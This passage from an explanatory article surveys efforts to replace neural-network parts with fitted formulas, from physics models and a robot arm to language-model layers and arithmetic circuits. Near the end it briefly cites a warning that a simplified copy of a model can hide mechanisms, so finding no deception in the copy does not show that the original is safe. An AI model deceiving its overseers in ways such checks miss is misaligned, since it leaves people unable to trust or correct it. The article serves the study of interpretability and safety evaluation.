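3. A symbolic regression program searches for a formula that turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.
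4. The engineers put the formula in place of the part.
5. They run the altered network on new data and measure how much worse it has become.

Without the last two steps, the only evidence for the formula is that it fits the recorded data.

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) is a software package that automates most of this. It uses PySR, which keeps the most accurate formula at each length and recommends the one where extra length reduced the error most. If the part has several outputs, each gets its own formula. Gradients can pass through the inserted formulas, so the rest of the network can train further and adapt to them.

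### Recovering known laws

Tan and colleagues first tried this on simulated particles that exert forces on one another. In their network, one subnetwork computes a message for each pair of particles, and a second computes each particle's acceleration from the sum of its messages. This division makes the search for formulas much easier. If each step has a million candidate formulas, a search on the raw data would have to cover a million times a million combinations, while separate searches would cover two million formulas in total.

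For a force that falls with the square of the distance *r*, one recovered message was, apart from constants,

*m*₂(Δ*x* + 0.59Δ*y*)/*r*³

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances along the two axes and *m*₂ is the other particle's mass. This is the right law, since Δ*x*/*r*³ is the horizontal part of a force proportional to 1/*r*². PySR's error halved from 0.026 to 0.013 when it reached this formula, and the next longer one hardly improved on it. The particle's own mass is missing. The messages may contain accelerations instead of forces, because the network predicts equally well either way.

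Whether PySR found the right form depended on the network's design. In the standard version, each message had 100 numbers, and PySR found the right form for four of the eight messages it examined. In another version, training gradually cut the messages down to two numbers, and PySR found the right form for all eight, with small errors such as a missing coordinate. Both versions predicted the accelerations about equally well, so a network can be accurate without having a part that a short formula describes.

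The package also recovered solutions to three equations from physics. For the heat equation, it returned sin(3.144*x*) · exp(−1.981*t*), while the true solution is sin(π*x*) · exp(−1.974*t*). Each network was trained on only ten data points, but the training loss included the differential equation, so the package did not discover an unknown law.

A third test used the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Replacing the network's central part with formulas nearly doubled the squared error on the training trajectory, from 8.2 to 15.7. Averaged over 200 other trajectories, however, the version with formulas was much more accurate than the original network. This improvement means that the formulas' predictions differ from the network's on new data, so they are a poor guide to what the network would do there.

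*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a disagreement in the opposite direction, where simplified versions of a model matched the original on familiar kinds of data but often did worse on new kinds.

### What a robot arm loses

*Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (Seabourne and Cicirello, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost when a network is distilled into formulas, using recordings from a six-jointed industrial robot. The network predicts the torque at each joint. It has separate outputs for the arm's mass distribution, potential energy and friction, so each formula describes a known physical quantity.

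| Model | Variation in torque explained | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.8% | 0.49 ms |
| Formulas for mass and energy, network for friction | 88.4% | 0.16 ms |
| Formulas only | 81.5% | 0.10 ms |
| Ordinary network without the physical structure | 88.1% | 0.19 ms |

Replacing the mass and energy outputs with formulas barely reduced accuracy and made the model three times faster. Friction was harder to replace. Its formula had two terms per joint, and adding more complex terms did not help.

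Even the successful formulas only approximate the true laws. The equations of motion for a jointed arm contain sines and cosines, but Seabourne and Cicirello chose polynomials for speed. Their candidate lists allow up to 322 terms for mass and energy together, though the fitting procedure drops small ones. The distillation also does not enforce all the physical constraints built into the network.

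### Formulas in place of language model layers

Tan and colleagues also tried distillation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers. In each layer, a feed-forward part transforms the 1,536 numbers that represent a token. That is far too many inputs for symbolic regression, so the researchers compressed the inputs to 32 weighted sums and the outputs to eight, and fitted eight formulas per layer.

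They measured the damage by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79. The table shows how much it rose when they replaced the least important layers, and how much it rose in two control experiments:

| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only, original layer kept | Layer removed | Gain in speed with formulas |
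|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

With seven layers replaced, the model was 19% faster, but its perplexity was 59% higher. For one to seven layers, using formulas did only a fifth to a third less damage than removing the layers. Tan and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the compression, which fits the first row. In the lower rows, the formulas do better than the compressed layers they imitate, so they must be computing something different. These layers were also the easy ones to replace. In the model's second layer, formulas raised the perplexity by nearly 2,000, while compression alone raised it by about 5.

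The researchers count all the versions with one to seven replaced layers among the best available compromises between speed and accuracy, but their measurements support this only up to four layers. With five replaced layers, the perplexity is 14.21. Llama-3.2-1B matches that and runs 14% faster, though perplexities of different model families are only roughly comparable.

The paper uses distillation to make a model faster, and it gives neither the layer formulas nor their lengths. Even short formulas would explain very little, because their variables are mixtures of 1,536 unnamed numbers. A reader could calculate with such a formula without knowing what it describes.

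Using variables that people already understand avoids this problem. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) describes formulas that use known physical quantities and are fitted to the output of a particle-physics classifier. But a formula fitted this way describes only the network's output and doesn't show how the network computes it.

It can also mislead about the answers. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B to multiply three-digit numbers, and PySR's preferred description of its replies was

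*x*₀*x*₁ + *x*₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin *x*₀)

A language model is unlikely to take the sine of a factor. The sine changes sharply from one whole number to the next, so it can single out a few numbers. At *x*₀ = 132, the denominator is almost zero, and for 132 × 200 the second term exceeds 20,000 in absolute value, while the correct answer is 26,400. The term probably fits a few large errors in the sample. The candidates also included plain *x*₀*x*₁, but the selection rule did not select it.

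The package can instead fit a formula to a network's behaviour near a single example. These local formulas usually matched the network more closely than the straight-line fits of LIME, a popular explanation method, but that comparison is a weak test of accuracy. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, three of the five local formulas matched its outputs worse than a constant would have.

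### How a language model adds without a calculator

Researchers can also try to work out a network's method by studying its internal numbers, then test their account by changing those numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) does this for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models with six to eight billion weights.

They found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as a point on a *helix*. Nine quantities describe it: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/*T* for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period works like a clock face on which the number sets the angle of the hand. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 6 + 7, this gives:

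| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 7 | Combined angle | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | an odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | remainder 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 108° | last digit 3 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 25.2° | 46.8° | last two digits 13 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the slowest clock, so a little noise could turn 13 into 12 or 14. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in small networks, where a single circle also gives high scores to the answer's neighbours. The faster clocks distinguish neighbouring numbers more clearly. But 13 and 113 have the same position on all four clocks, so the ninth quantity, *a* itself, is needed to distinguish them.

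On their account, GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, adds two numbers in four steps. It represents both numbers as helices, and a few attention heads (parts that copy information between tokens) bring these to the last token. Feed-forward parts in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer.

To test the first step, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a problem with a different first number. They then replaced the internal state for that number with the one their helix formula predicts for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21 points, about 86% of the 8.34-point rise they got by inserting the model's real state for the original number. A polynomial of the same size raised the score by 3.09 points. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the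 formula's success does not come from a helix being able to fit anything.

No single figure shows how much of the whole calculation this explains. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of its 28 feed-forward layers accounted for 95% of theirs. These figures show which parts of the model do the calculation, but not whether the explanation is correct. A better measure is how well the model performs when formulas replace the real inputs to its neurons. The researchers wrote a formula made of cosines for each of about 4,600 important neurons, and with these in place the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

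Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the helices using identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they could not find this central step in the network. The helix also fits other tasks less well. It accounted for 66% of the effect for multiplication by 1.5.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers a rival account, arguing that models use a "bag of heuristics" in which single neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that follows the period-10 clock also responds to a particular last digit. Different models may also add in different ways. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how they organise those representations for use.

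*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shape of a model's representations can easily mislead us about how it computes. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle, but it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. The same 28 neurons in one layer do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

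On many month questions that Llama got wrong, the copied state still produced the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. The model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

### Replacing what a model knows about a problem

In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported a much larger replacement. They worked with GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, and replaced its internal states for every token of a problem, in all its layers, with the output of one kind of equation:

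state = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

The sum has one term for each symbol read so far. In each term, *f* and *r* are lists of numbers that stand for the symbol and its role in the problem, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The researchers fitted these lists, along with *W* and *b*, to the model's real states.

GPT-OSS then answered from the substitutes almost as well as before. Across six kinds of task in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar, accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested edits. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the term for the 3 and added one for an 8, which should have changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 types was 90%.

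This is strong evidence about how the model stores a problem, but little evidence about how the model solves it. Each term depends on a single symbol, so the equation has no term for a product such as 3 × −4. The altered model has to compute the product afterwards, in steps the equation doesn't cover. McCoy and colleagues state that they don't explain how the network produces its states either, and they chose the possible roles by hand.

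In a further test, the researchers left certain combinations of symbol and role out when fitting the equation, then tested it on those combinations. It did clearly better than chance on five of the six tasks but not on arithmetic, where it may amount to a table of separately memorised pairs.

In another experiment, a separate network had to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's state at the final full stop. It succeeded 71% of the time with the real states and 96% with the equation's substitutes. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the symbolic pattern only approximately and that the equation gives a cleaner version of it. Like the Lorenz formulas, the equation is tidier than the network it describes.

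### Which approach to choose

| | Formula built in | Formula fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | exact for the component | approximate, and unknown until somebody tests it |
| Accuracy | can make the whole system worse | no effect on the original network, but a loss if the formula replaces a part |
| Cost | a special design, and new training for new functions | minutes on a laptop for a small part; over 3,000 hours of GPU time for GPT-OSS |
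| Reach | the functions its designers provided | any part of a network whose internals are accessible |

A built-in formula is exact, but when a program shortens it for human readers, as Gao and colleagues do with MorphingNet, the shortened version may again be an approximation.

The best reason to build a formula in is that a reader can rule out computations the symbolic component could not have performed. OccamLLM's calculator, for example, could have used only 32 expression graphs, all of which are known. Fitted formulas and other simplified copies of a network do not give this assurance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a copy may contain mechanisms the original lacks, and that finding no sign of deception in the copy does not show that the original is safe.

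The case for fitting formulas afterwards is that most of the computation in capable models happens in parts that nobody designed to be readable. Llama, for example, learned a way to add months that no designer gave it. A built-in calculator would not have revealed this, or that Llama's mistakes came after the addition. Fitting formulas can also show that a network has not learned what its accuracy suggests. Tan and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and others on transformers that predicted planetary orbits accurately. Formulas fitted to the transformers' predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of which was Newton's.

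Building the formula in is safer for a new system with a narrow task, such as a controller or a calculator. Fitting is usually the only option for an existing language model, and the fitted formula deserves trust only as far as interventions have tested it. The two approaches can also be combined. Distillation worked best with the particles and the robot arm, where the designers had given each part of the network a separate physical role before fitting a formula.
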